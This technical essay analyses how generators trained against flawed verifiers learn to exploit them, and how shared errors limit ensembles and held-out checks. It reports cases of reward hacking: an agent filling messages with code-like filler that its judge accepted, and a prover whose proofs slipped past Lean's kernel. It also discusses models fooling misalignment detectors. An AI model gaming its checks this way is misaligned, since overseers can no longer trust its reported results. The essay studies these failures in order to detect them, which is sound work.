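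Little would have been missed in this experiment by counting only candidates. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra tests, and training did not raise that share. Because the tests only accept or reject programs, a best-of-n search has to choose arbitrarily among those that pass. The programs it chose would probably have been wrong about as often before training as after.

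The extra tests are also imperfect. Only about half of the disputed programs had real bugs, and the other disputes came from causes such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The runs lasted only 400 steps, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Engineers can find many of the tasks where a verifier accepts wrong programs before training, with little compute. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where the verifier accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others.

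### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

Each error in the leaky tests affected only one task. Li and colleagues tested whether an exploit that works on many tasks behaves differently. They used a setting small enough to calculate every probability. A tiny transformer chose among 100 two-digit answers to each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the verifier's overall error rate.

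Before training, exploits made up about 13% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. Reinforcement learning reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs.

A short calculation explains the direction. Let V be the model's average pass rate, and suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer with the same probability on every problem. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more or less likely according to how far its reward exceeds the average. On a problem that accepts the wrong answer, the excess is 1 − V. On one that rejects it, the excess is −V. The problems share weights, so these pushes combine. If a fraction u of the problems accept the answer, the average push is

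$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

The wrong answer therefore spreads if the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the model's pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so an exploit can spread at first and shrink later. The verifier's overall error rate doesn't appear in the formula. Li and colleagues caution that the formula covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and that the others are about as large, so it suggests a direction but can't be used to forecast the final mix.

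When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer made a detectable difference. This confirmed that shared weights were responsible for the effect.

With training steps three times larger, the shared exploit grew to about 73% of accepted answers, while exploits unique to one problem still shrank. With even larger steps, the unique exploits grew too. The verifier's score was nearly perfect at the two smaller step sizes, so engineers couldn't have relied on it to choose between them.

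A strong KL penalty preserved the original mixture of correct answers and exploits, which would help with a shared exploit. But when exploits were unique, unrestricted training already removed most of them, and the penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The most practical result is that two repairs to a verifier can remove the same number of errors but lead to different accuracy after training. The researchers started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to each. One patch removed the shared answer, and another removed all the unique ones. Each eliminated 64 errors, and the verifier's reward during training did not reveal a difference between them. After training with small steps, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the unique ones removed. With larger steps, the gap averaged 38 percentage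 points.

All these results come from exploits that the researchers planted and a network with about 100,000 parameters, so the figures may not apply to large language models.

### An agent that fooled its judge

Researchers can also find exploitation when they aren't looking for it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out errands on a simulated smartphone, such as finding information in a user's messages and calendar. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. It requires exact matches for details such as identifiers, and uses a language model to judge whether free text means the same thing.

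When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit tasks whose only checked action was the final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complicated text that looked like code but contained no meaningful answer, and the judge accepted it.

The researchers added a check on writing style that wasn't specific to any task and didn't require a better judge. They saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments. They don't report how often the agent fooled the judge before or after the change, or whether the untrained agent ever wrote such messages. If it almost never did, a small best-of-n search would have been safe with the untrained agent but not with the trained one.

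In a hand-labelled set of 450 attempts, 99% of the attempts the verifier accepted were correct. The attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so this figure is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would be on an agent trained against it. Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference actions, but they note that those tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated.

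### Proofs that Lean's kernel never checked

Verification can fail even in formal proof, where verifiers are supposed to be error-free. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to write proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean's front end interprets what the user wrote and passes the result to the kernel, a small program that checks every logical step. Some of the proofs that the model's developers counted as successes had never reached the kernel.

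Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarized the problem on the Lean community's public chat. The developers had apparently checked proofs only through an interactive interface to Lean 4.9.0. Some proofs combined a command that leaves a gap to be filled in later with an unusual change of mathematical type. This triggered a bug in the front end, which failed to report the gap and dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. The interface showed no error, so the proofs looked successful.

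The fault affected at least three proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition problems, and two were the smaller 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by less than one percentage point, but suspected that the fault affected more proofs, because the change of type that helped trigger it was common in the smaller model's proofs.

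Checking only for reported errors was too weak, but Rute points out that stricter checks already existed. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. Requesting this list would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Another standard tool rechecks finished proofs with the kernel, but on its own it would have missed the fault because there was no finished theorem to recheck. The front end was already fixed in newer versions of Lean.

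Rute writes that the model had learned this trick. Another participant in the discussion said this was standard behaviour for models trained by reinforcement learning, which will use any exploit they find. That is plausible, but the discussion gives no figures for how often the model wrote such proofs before training, so we can't tell whether training made the exploit common or it turned up by chance among a large number of attempts. In the second case, counting attempts would have given adequate warning.

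*ProofGate*, a 2026 audit of released proofs by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, found no remaining cases of this kind. The audit covered 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B, all of problems from the miniF2F benchmark. Every proof passed the kernel-level check, and none contained a gap. Eleven of Kimina's proofs failed a stricter standard because they relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The audit could not cover a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files described as proofs contained only the benchmark's problem statements, with gaps where the proofs should be.

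The clean result for DeepSeek is a little surprising, because one of the faulty proofs reported in 2025 was for miniF2F. DeepSeek may have replaced or withdrawn that proof before the audit. Either way, checking the released proofs now can't show which proofs earned rewards during training.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. An automated comparison of meaning suggested that 15.2% of the formal statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set did not match the original problems. The generator did not cause these benchmark errors, but they mean that the verifier can accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

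### Equal budgets for trained and untrained generators

Best-of-n alone can produce the same kind of exploitation as training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied models that learn from the verdicts of a language-model judge without access to correct answers. It then repeated the test without training, by drawing 16 programs per problem and keeping the one the judge preferred. The judge's verdicts on the selected programs exceeded the programs' results on real tests by 0.59 when a small model judged its own programs, and by 0.38 when a larger model judged them. Changing one word of the instructions made some other judges switch from rejecting too many programs to strongly overrating them. All the selection in this test took place within the counted search, so a log of 16 candidates would have described it accurately.

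None of the experiments described here compares a trained generator with an untrained one at the same best-of-n budget, with the flawed verifier choosing the winners and a better judge scoring them. That comparison would directly test the central claim about search budgets. With one candidate each, any difference in exploitation would be due to training. Repeating the comparison with 4, 16 and 64 candidates would show whether further search widens the difference. The experiment would also need a third generator, equally skilled but trained on an accurate verifier, because skill alone changes how often correct answers compete with exploits. The access-policy task would suit this experiment well, since Arunkumar and colleagues already have the exact score and a model trained on it.

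The table gives estimates for the multiplication problems, based on published figures and on the assumption that the search picks at random among accepted answers. The untrained model's probabilities come from the distribution that Li and colleagues trained it to match, and the trained models' probabilities come from those models' measured results.

| Generator | One answer is an exploit | Winner of best-of-16 is an exploit |
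|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5% | 12% |
| Trained, a different exploit for each problem | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Trained, one exploit shared by all problems | 16% | 16% |
| The same, with training steps three times larger | 73% | 73% |

For the untrained model, search more than triples the exploit rate because, on problems the model can't solve, it keeps drawing answers until one passes. The trained models already pass almost every time, so drawing more answers doesn't change their exploit rates. With 16 candidates for each model, training against a flawed verifier could therefore have made the operator almost five times safer or six times less safe.

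## Do separately trained verifiers make different mistakes?

Once a generator has learned to exploit a verifier's errors, changing the number of candidates may make little difference. A second verifier might still catch the exploits, but only where its errors differ from the first one's.

### Two verifiers that each accept 5% of bad candidates

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of bad candidates that two verifiers accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their acceptances. If the verifiers err independently, ρ is 0, and if they accept exactly the same bad candidates, it is 1. The definition of correlation gives the share that both accept:

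$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

If two verifiers each accept 5% of incorrect proposals and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.25%, a twentyfold improvement over one verifier. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept 2.6%, so adding the second verifier removes only about half of the first one's errors.

These rates apply to an ordinary mix of bad candidates. Suppose training has changed the mix so that the first verifier accepts every bad candidate the generator produces. If the generator draws evenly from the first verifier's errors, the second accepts 2.625/5, or 52.5%, of them. This conditional rate is the relevant one for a trained generator. For two verifiers with the same error rate f, it equals f + ρ(1−f), so it can't fall below ρ however accurate they are. If each accepts only 1% of bad candidates and ρ stays at 0.5, the second still accepts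 50.5% of the first one's errors.

A real proposal generator may not draw evenly. If the only exploit the grid operator's generator has learned is to rely on the gas power station whose ramp rate is overstated, a second simulator with the correct ramp rate will reject all of its exploits, but one built from the same wrong data sheet will accept them all.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

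Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them all on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

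Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs shared many more failures than others. Program 20 failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which program 8, from the other university, failed. The correlation between their failures is 0.59, but program 20 would catch none of program 8's errors, while program 8 would catch 65% of program 20's. Program 24 failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any program from the other university.

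About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the student programmers' development process had been too casual. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own six-program study, which found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in their critics' studies for which failure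 rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults can't establish whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The six-program study had not reported a statistical test of independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics. That experiment did test for independence and also rejected it.

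In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 700 inputs per million for a single program to about 40, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million, a factor of more than 600. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

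### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this approach again. But the models may have more in common with each other than the students did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's public Helm leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess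 may come from the questions.

More accurate models agreed more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 14 points more often on Helm. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that listed the architecture of all its models.

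Choosing models from different companies is therefore weak protection against shared mistakes. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They compared each of 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

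### What each measure of similarity counts

The same models can look very similar or fairly different depending on which questions are counted. In Kim and colleagues' figures, an average pair of Helm models from different developers gave the same answer on 69% of all questions, 60% of the questions both got wrong, and 24% of the questions at least one got wrong. The 69% is high partly because accurate models agree whenever they are both right.

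Two other measures correct for accuracy. Both have the form

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}},$$

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), requires them to choose the same answer. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, when these are available, instead of only its top choice.

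The table applies the measures to three invented pairs of models, using only their top choices. Every model gets 80% of four-option questions right. In pair A, both models are wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%. In pair B, both are wrong on 4%, as expected if their errors were independent, and they give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. In pair C, the models are always wrong on the same questions but never give the same wrong answer.

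| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, all questions | 76% | 66% | 80% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Share of one model's wrong answers that the other repeats | 30% | 12% | 0% |

If a verifier accepts an answer only when it matches its own answer, the last row is the conditional rate from the two-verifier example. No other measure ranks the pairs in the same order. Pair C has the highest CAPA because its models are right on the same questions, yet each model would catch all of the other's errors.

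We can estimate the last row for the average Helm pair. If the two models are equally accurate, it is the harmonic mean of the 60% and the 24%, or about 34%. If the models were independent and chose evenly among the wrong options, the figure would be only about 10% at the accuracy these figures imply. The estimate is rough because it treats averages over many pairs as if they described one pair.

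### Accepting a model's own errors

Verifiers often judge an answer directly instead of comparing it with their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% versus 41%). Showing that similarity causes this bias would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

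*Verification Mirage* compares errors by source more directly. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to five sets of questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher than for other models' errors.

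An odds ratio can make the difference in acceptance rates look larger than it is. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. At that rate, the odds ratios imply that a model would accept 22% to 51% of another model's wrong answers. A different model as the verifier clearly helps, but it would still accept many errors.

Having the same model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer helps less than we might expect. The new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time.

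### Two languages for one specification

Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers learn from hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change their designs to avoid them instead of relying on chance to make designs differ. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try something similar with formal specifications written by language models. Such a specification can be used to verify code, but a wrong one can accept incorrect programs.

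The usual remedy, sampling many specifications and choosing the most common one, fails when the model tends to repeat a mistake. In one task, the correct output was the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications, 8 wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position existed, and only 5 were correct.

Dai and colleagues instead make the model write the specification in two different languages:

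1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard formal language.
2. An algorithm cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments to build two new languages. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but no specification has the same structure in both.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

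They tested this on two programming benchmarks with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash in two modes, measuring how often two wrong specifications were wrong in exactly the same way. Using two languages instead of one lowered this rate from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench. More than half of the original rate therefore remained on both benchmarks.

Depending on the model and benchmark, 44–69% of the accepted specifications were correct by the strictest standard, which meant passing the available tests, including rejecting wrong outputs from every buggy program tried. Choosing the most common specification was correct 26–63% of the time.

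The method also left most tasks unresolved. It accepted a specification for 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while choosing the most common specification produced one for 73% and 49%. But the model's initial samples contained a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks, so many of the most common specifications must be wrong. The method's own false acceptances occurred mostly when none of the initial specifications was correct, and a second language can't help much if the model has misunderstood the task.

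### Different training data

Training verifiers on different data should help when an error comes from the data, as with the wrong data sheet. The evidence for language models is indirect. Different developers presumably use somewhat different data, yet having different developers lowered agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 points on Helm. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues varied only the training data, so their results don't show how much truly separate data would help. Separate data may also be hard to obtain, because many models train on much of the same public text, and a model trained on another's outputs can acquire some of its traits.

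### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several verifiers, such as reward models trained from different random starting points. If m scores have errors with the same variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. For their third data set, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for 450 pairs. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which is a realistic value for ρ. At that value, averaging 20 ratings reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent, and no number of models could reduce it by more than 19%. The true correlation may be lower, because an odd human rating makes all the models appear to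 err in the same direction.

The candidates that every verifier accepts also matter more for exploits than averages do. In the earlier example, each verifier accepts 5% of bad candidates, with a correlation of 0.5. That correlation could arise because all of them accept the same 2.56% of bad candidates and err independently on the rest. Requiring two verifiers to accept would then lower the false acceptance rate from 5% to 2.63%, but requiring a third would lower it only to 2.57%. A panel of models from different companies, like the one that judged the rubric-trained models, can have the same weakness.

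If engineers then train the generator on the ensemble's combined verdict, hidden optimization acts on the ensemble as it would on a single verifier. Because all members must accept an output, exploits that fool only one get no reward, so training would favor the 2.56% that fool every member. Adding more members of the same kind would not catch them.

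## Can a held-out verifier reveal what the generator has learned?

Engineers can also check a generator with a *held-out verifier*, one whose scores were not used to make or choose the generator. They score the same outputs with this verifier and with the one used in training, then track the gap between the two scores. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls, the generator may be learning the training verifier's errors. The panel in the rubric experiments served as a held-out verifier.

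The gap is harder to interpret than it looks. Researchers who design molecules by computer worked through many of the difficulties before anyone applied the method to language models.

### Two controls for designed molecules

In drug design, a generator can propose molecules while a model fitted to laboratory results predicts whether each one will act on a target protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) asked in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* whether generators exploit such models. For each of three proteins, they split the laboratory data in half and trained three models:

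- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximize its score.
- The model control learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

All three were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that predict activity. The optimization model and the model control were trained on the same molecules, so a gap between their scores comes from randomness in growing the trees. A gap between the optimization model and the data control also reflects patterns that happened to occur in only one half of the data. If this second gap is larger, the excess roughly measures how much the particular training data contributed.

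*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, reports that the optimization score rose above both control scores for all three proteins and all three generators. The gap was larger for the data control score, which sometimes fell while the optimization score was still rising. The generated molecules also came to resemble the first half of the data more than the second. Many high-scoring molecules contained structures that a chemist would reject, such as chains of atoms too unstable to make. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the scoring model.

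### Models that disagreed before any search

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) objected that this conclusion assumes ordinary molecules with high optimization scores would also get high control scores. To check, they set aside a tenth of the data, trained the three models on the rest, and scored the unseen molecules and their close chemical relatives.

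The optimization and data control models gave different scores even to molecules that no generator had searched for. The difference grew with the optimization score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules on all three proteins. For one protein, EGFR, the best molecules had optimization scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. The EGFR data contained only 40 active molecules, which left about 18 to train each model.

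A gap like this appears whenever two noisy scores agree imperfectly. Suppose the two scores have the same average μ and the same spread, their correlation is r, and the relationship between them is a straight line. Ordinary outputs with a training score of a then have an average held-out score of

$$m(a)=\mu+r\,(a-\mu),$$

so the expected gap is (1−r)(a−μ), which grows with the score. With an average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.25, molecules that score 0.5 on one model average only 0.2 on the other.

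### The gap to expect at the same score

Engineers therefore need to compare the gap after training with the gap that untrained outputs show at the same score. Let A be the training verifier's score and B the held-out verifier's, and estimate m(a) by averaging B over untrained outputs with A = a. The average gap for the trained generator splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[A-B]=\mathrm{E}[A-m(A)]+\mathrm{E}[m(A)-B].$$

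The term E[A−m(A)] is the gap we would expect from the scores alone. The term E[m(A)−B] is the excess, which is positive if trained outputs do worse on the held-out verifier than untrained outputs with the same training score.

Langevin and colleagues did this with whole distributions instead of averages. They sorted the unseen molecules into 25 score ranges and, for every generated molecule, drew ten control scores from the matching range. The average control scores during optimization stayed within the interval that held 95% of these draws. They concluded that the original disagreement could explain the whole gap.

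That is a weak test of whether exploitation occurred. The interval appears to describe individual molecules, whose scores vary far more than averages do, so the average could drop a lot and still stay inside it. Among the unseen molecules, the gap between the optimization score and the model control also did not grow with the score, so the original disagreement explains the gap less well. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out exploitation.

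They also built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start, and in those tasks the control scores kept up with the optimization score. However, they also changed the molecules the generators started from. For one task, they put very similar molecules in opposite halves of the data, which probably made the two models' errors more alike and the control less independent.

Even a precise estimate of the excess would miss much of the hidden optimization. Best-of-n selects only on the training score, so a winner with a given score is otherwise an ordinary output with that score, and the excess is zero no matter how large n is. The same is true of the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also selects only on the score.

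In the earlier example of a generator trained until all its answers passed, exact conditioning made exploits about a thousand times as common but left them at 1% of accepted answers, so even a perfect held-out verifier would show no excess. If training had instead made every answer an exploit, the verifier would show an excess of 99 percentage points. The excess therefore shows whether training did something worse than select on the score. To learn how many exploits the generator now produces, engineers need the held-out verdicts on all its outputs.

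The comparison also needs untrained outputs that score as high as the trained ones. Finding 100 outputs from the untrained generator's top 0.1% takes about 100,000 draws. The study of leaky test suites came close to this comparison. It ran the extra tests on programs generated before and after training that had passed the original tests, and it found no excess.

### A wrong model and reused data

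Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, separate two reasons why a model overrates the molecules it helped to create. Let f be the fitted model, f* the true property, and f∞ the model that the same method would learn from unlimited data of the same kind. Averaging over the trained generator's molecules M,

$$\mathrm{E}[f(M)-f^*(M)]=\mathrm{E}[f(M)-f_\infty(M)]+\mathrm{E}[f_\infty(M)-f^*(M)].$$

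They call E[f(M)−f∞(M)] the reuse-and-finiteness bias. It arises because the data are limited and the same data shaped both the generator and the score. E[f∞(M)−f*(M)] is the misspecification bias. It arises when the method can't represent the true property exactly, so it fits typical molecules well but may fit poorly on the unusual ones that the generator finds.

The reuse-and-finiteness bias can't be negative if the trained generator is the best possible one for f and f equals f∞ on average over data sets. Call the best generator for f∞ the ideal generator. The trained generator scores at least as high as the ideal generator under f. The ideal generator has the same average score under f as under f∞. Under f∞, the ideal generator scores at least as high as the trained one. So, on average, the trained generator scores at least as high under f as under f∞.

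Splitting the data and scoring with a second model removes the effect of reuse, because the generator has never adapted to the second model's chance errors. But a model fitted to limited data can still be wrong on average, even for molecules chosen independently of it, and an even split roughly doubles this part of the bias compared with using all the data. Splitting also doesn't reduce misspecification bias, because both models come from the same method.

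Kajino and colleagues therefore prefer a *bootstrap*. They draw new data sets from the original one with replacement, train a generator and a model on each, and measure how much higher each new model scores its own generator than the original model does. They average these differences to estimate the reuse-and-finiteness bias, then subtract it. In their experiments, this took 20 extra generators and improved the estimates but did not remove all of the bias.

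With 128 training molecules, the misspecification bias was roughly twice the reuse-and-finiteness bias. Generators trained on different samples were also very similar, which suggests that most of the smaller bias came from having little data. A held-out model would therefore probably have removed only a small part of the total bias. The "true" property in this experiment was a model fitted to a larger database. Keeping the generator close to known molecules did reduce misspecification bias, though it also lowered performance somewhat.

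### A standard fix that makes reuse worse

Holding out data for the wrong part of the process can increase the bias. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies rules for choosing whom to treat under a budget, such as which 20% of customers should get a special offer. The analyst learns the rule from past results, then uses the same results to estimate what the rule would earn. A common precaution is *cross-fitting*, which predicts each person's outcome with a model trained without that person's result.

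Li tested an estimator that starts from these predictions and corrects them using the observed errors. In all eight settings with known true effects, the estimator was too optimistic, and cross-fitting only the prediction model increased its bias by 16–36%.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule selects two similar customers, each of whom would really spend \$10 on average after an offer. Only one of them got an offer in the past. That customer happened to spend \$12, which is partly why the rule favors such people. Each customer had a 50% chance of an offer, so the estimator counts the observed error twice to stand in for the missing one. A model that has seen the \$12 might predict \$11 for this customer and \$10 for the other, which gives an estimate of

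$$\frac{11+2(12-11)+10}{2}=11.50$$

per customer. A cross-fitted model predicts \$10 for both, and the estimate rises to

$$\frac{10+2(12-10)+10}{2}=12.$$

The model trained on the result had fit some of the chance variation in it, which made the correction smaller. With cross-fitting, the correction included all of that variation, but the rule still depended on the same variation.

The remedy was to learn a new rule on part of the data and test it on the rest. This cut the bias by 58–92%, but it measures the performance of the learning procedure, not of the one rule learned from all the data. Seven of the eight settings also used the same underlying population. For the grid operator, the equivalent mistake would be to refit the second simulator, however carefully, on records already used to choose the generator.

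### Scoring twice during training

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 verifiers for robots and propose making double scoring routine. At each checkpoint, engineers would take the attempts that the training verifier passed and report what fraction a panel of unseen verifiers rejects. They would also compare the first and last checkpoints by computing

$$\frac{\text{gain in the panel's score}}{\text{gain in the training verifier's score}}.$$

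A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain, and 0 means that it confirms none. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains alongside the ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small. They say nobody has yet made these measurements for learned robot verifiers, though the same procedure works for any generator, including a language model.

Langevin and colleagues' objection applies to this ratio too. In the straight-line example, selecting on the training score alone gives a ratio of r, because the panel's average rises by r for each point of training score. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.3 on untrained outputs, a ratio of 0.3 would not indicate unusual exploitation. But if the panel were accurate, 70% of the apparent improvement would still not be real.

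AI safety researchers have discussed a related experiment on detectors of misaligned behaviour in language models. The experiment would involve training a model against one of several detectors, then measuring how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other detectors become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. This would show whether a model that learns to fool one detector also fools the others, which matters more for this purpose than how correlated the detectors are on ordinary outputs.

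This experiment needs a baseline and cases where researchers know that the behaviour occurred. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are blatant and 20 are subtle, and an unused detector catches 95% of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, or 86% overall. If training removes only the blatant cases, the detector's success rate falls to 50% even though the model has not learned to fool it. So researchers would have to compare cases that were equally hard to detect before training.

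### How a held-out verifier loses its status

A verifier stops being held out once its scores influence engineers' choice of generator. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping optimization when the control scores level off. This is a sensible use of a control, but the stopping point then depends on the control's errors.

One such decision reveals little. Suppose a generator fixed in advance has a 0.1% chance of fooling the held-out verifier. Langevin and colleagues ran each generator for 151 rounds, and using the verifier to choose among 151 checkpoints can raise this chance to at most about 15%. If the engineers also use it to choose among seven such runs, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These bounds describe the worst case, and experience with developers repeatedly testing on the same benchmarks suggests that chance errors usually do much less damage.

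Engineers can also pass on information from the held-out verifier without using it to select a generator. If they study the outputs it rejected and patch the training verifier to reject them too, the next generator learns indirectly from the held-out verdicts. The patch may improve the training verifier, but a smaller gap on the next run is weaker evidence than it would have been without the patch, because the training verifier now includes part of the test.

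A held-out verifier's measured accuracy can also go out of date even if nobody acts on its scores. Wan and colleagues discuss *conformal* margins, which engineers calculate by running a verifier on outputs with known outcomes and finding a margin that covers, say, 95% of its errors. The 95% applies only while new outputs come from the same pool. Further training or filtering changes the pool, so engineers must remeasure the errors on outputs from the new generator. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee holds only in the long run.

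### Errors that cancel out of the gap

Write V for an output's true value, and let the two verifiers report A = V + e₁ and B = V + e₂. The gap is then

$$A-B=e_1-e_2.$$

Subtracting one verifier's score from the other's cancels the true value, along with any error the verifiers share. If the second simulator were built from the same wrong data sheet, the grid operator would see no gap even if training had led the generator to exploit that error in every plan.

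Langevin and colleagues found something similar on the two tasks where the control scores rose along with the optimized score. One of the generators still proposed molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of linked sulphur atoms, which the researchers considered highly unlike real drugs. The scoring models were trained to predict activity against a protein, so their scores didn't measure whether a molecule would make a usable drug.

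A large gap doesn't show which verifier is wrong, either. A held-out verifier that underrates the generator's good but unfamiliar plans produces the same gap as a training verifier that overrates its bad ones. To find out which is wrong, engineers have to measure V itself on some of the outputs, for example with a laboratory test. If 300 randomly chosen outputs all pass an accurate check, engineers can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the generator's outputs are exploits, even if the two verifiers share errors.

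## How can a generator be kept independent, and when is it unnecessary?

Engineers can estimate how often a generator produces exploits by accurately checking a few hundred of its outputs, but this is expensive, and they have to repeat it whenever the generator changes. They could instead try to stop the generator from learning the verifier's errors, but most ways of doing this also withhold information that would help the generator do its job better.

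### A generator older than the verifier

If developers froze a model's weights before a verifier existed, the weights can't contain anything learned from the verifier's verdicts, manual or bug reports. For example, if the grid operator finishes a new simulator in June and draws plans from a language model frozen in January, the model can't have learned about any flaw that is new in the simulator.

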